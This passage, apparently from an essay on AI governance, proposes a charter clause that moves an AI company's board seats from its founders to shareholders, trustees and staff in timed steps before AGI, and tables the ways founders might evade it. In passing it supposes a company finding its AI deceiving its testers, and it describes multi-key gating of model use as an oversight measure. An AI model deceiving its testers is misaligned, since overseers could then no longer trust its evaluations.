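A stronger promise would reduce the founders' control in steps before AGI. In a hypothetical listed AI company with nine directors and one vote per share, the founders' only special power is the right to appoint some of the directors.

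| Step | Time after signing | Size of largest training run, compared with signing | Founders' seats | Shareholders' seats | Trustees' seats | Staff seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 months | 3 times | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 months | 10 times | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 18 months | 30 times | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Each step takes effect on its scheduled date or when the company starts a training run that uses the stated amount of computing power, whichever comes first. Nobody has to declare that AGI has arrived. An outside panel can bring a step forward if it finds that the company's AI can do most of the company's research unaided, but it can't delay a step.

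The founders lose their majority at the first step, and no other group ever gets one. After the last step, any two of the three remaining groups can outvote the third. Outside institutions named in the charter choose the trustees, so the founders can't pick them. Each group that will gain a seat elects a reserve director in advance, who replaces the founders' appointee on the day the step takes effect.

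Only the trustees can propose to postpone a step. They can do so once, for up to three months, and a majority of unaffiliated shares must approve. Any other change to the clause needs the consent of those shareholders, the trustees and the state attorney general.

If the founders resist, shareholders, trustees, employees or the attorney general can go to court. The clause also adapts the keys that Bostrom and Forethought propose, giving one each to the company, the trustees, the attorney general and two suppliers of computing power. The data centres run the most advanced models only while at least three of the five key holders confirm that the board has changed as promised. Before each step, outside testers check that the AI doesn't take orders from departing directors.

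Founders could try to escape this clause in most of the ways that have worked at other companies, and in a few new ones.

| Way to keep control | How the founders might use it | What would block it |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the clause | Use their own shares to pass an extension, as Jeff Green did | Separate consent of unaffiliated shareholders, trustees and the attorney general |
| Manage the vote | Combine the extension with a popular proposal, or adjourn until it passes | One question per vote, with no adjournment |
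| Move or merge the company | Adopt a new charter in another state | The same three consents as for an amendment |
| Create new shares or a voting trust | Win the shareholders' seats with extra votes | A 10% limit on the founders' combined votes for those seats |
| Delay the trigger | Split a large training run into smaller ones | Fixed dates, and auditors who add related runs together |
| Leave seats empty | Obstruct the choice of new directors | Reserve directors elected in advance |
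| Move the technology | Sell the model weights to a company they control | The clause binds any buyer, and the key holders can refuse to run the model |
| Wait for looser rules | Lobby a stock exchange or regulator | The limit is in the charter, not the listing rules |
| Ask for payment | Demand money to leave | The step happens without their agreement |
| Use the staff | Encourage employees to threaten to resign | Nothing fully blocks this, though staff have seats of their own |

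The clause is much stronger before AGI than after it. To keep running the models after breaking the promise, the founders would need to win over two of the other four key holders. If each had an independent 10% chance of giving in, the founders would succeed about 5% of the time, and at 30% each, about 35% of the time. But the chances wouldn't be independent, because founders with AGI could offer all four the same bribe or make them all the same threat. Better methods could also produce AGI without larger training runs, possibly before the first date.

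### The case against fixed commitments

A handover date chosen now could fall at a dangerous moment. The new directors might take over just as the company discovered that its AI was deceiving its testers, or while a reckless rival was a month behind. Bostrom argues that the faster AI develops, the more the outcome will depend on the judgement of the people in key positions. A careful founder who knows the technology might handle such a crisis better than a divided board.

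The recipient could also be worse than the founder. Shareholders might want to release a model too early, and a government with a key might become authoritarian. Even a wide distribution of power may not last. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people soon sold theirs for very little, and a few insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

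People who commit early know less about AGI than they will later, so Forethought suggests making agreements temporary. But it warns that as an agreement nears its end, each side has a reason to race for a stronger bargaining position, and the stronger side can then dictate the new terms.

The best approach is to specify in advance only the end of one group's control and leave the permanent arrangements for later. Under the model clause, the final board stays in place until its members agree on something better. No group has a majority on that board, so none can keep control by delaying, as the United States could at Intelsat. If one group turns out to be reckless, the other two can outvote it, which isn't possible with a founder who appoints most of the board.

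The steps also make a sudden change less likely, because the new directors join over 18 months. If a step falls during a crisis, the trustees can ask for a delay. Unlike a founder deciding for herself, they have little reason to invent an emergency, because they and the other incoming groups are waiting for the seats.

A founder can also remain chief executive after the last step and make the quick decisions a crisis requires, but she can no longer choose the people who can dismiss her. No clause can prevent them from dismissing a good founder at the wrong time, which could do serious damage. But a later board could reappoint her, while a bad founder who kept control until after AGI might be impossible to remove.
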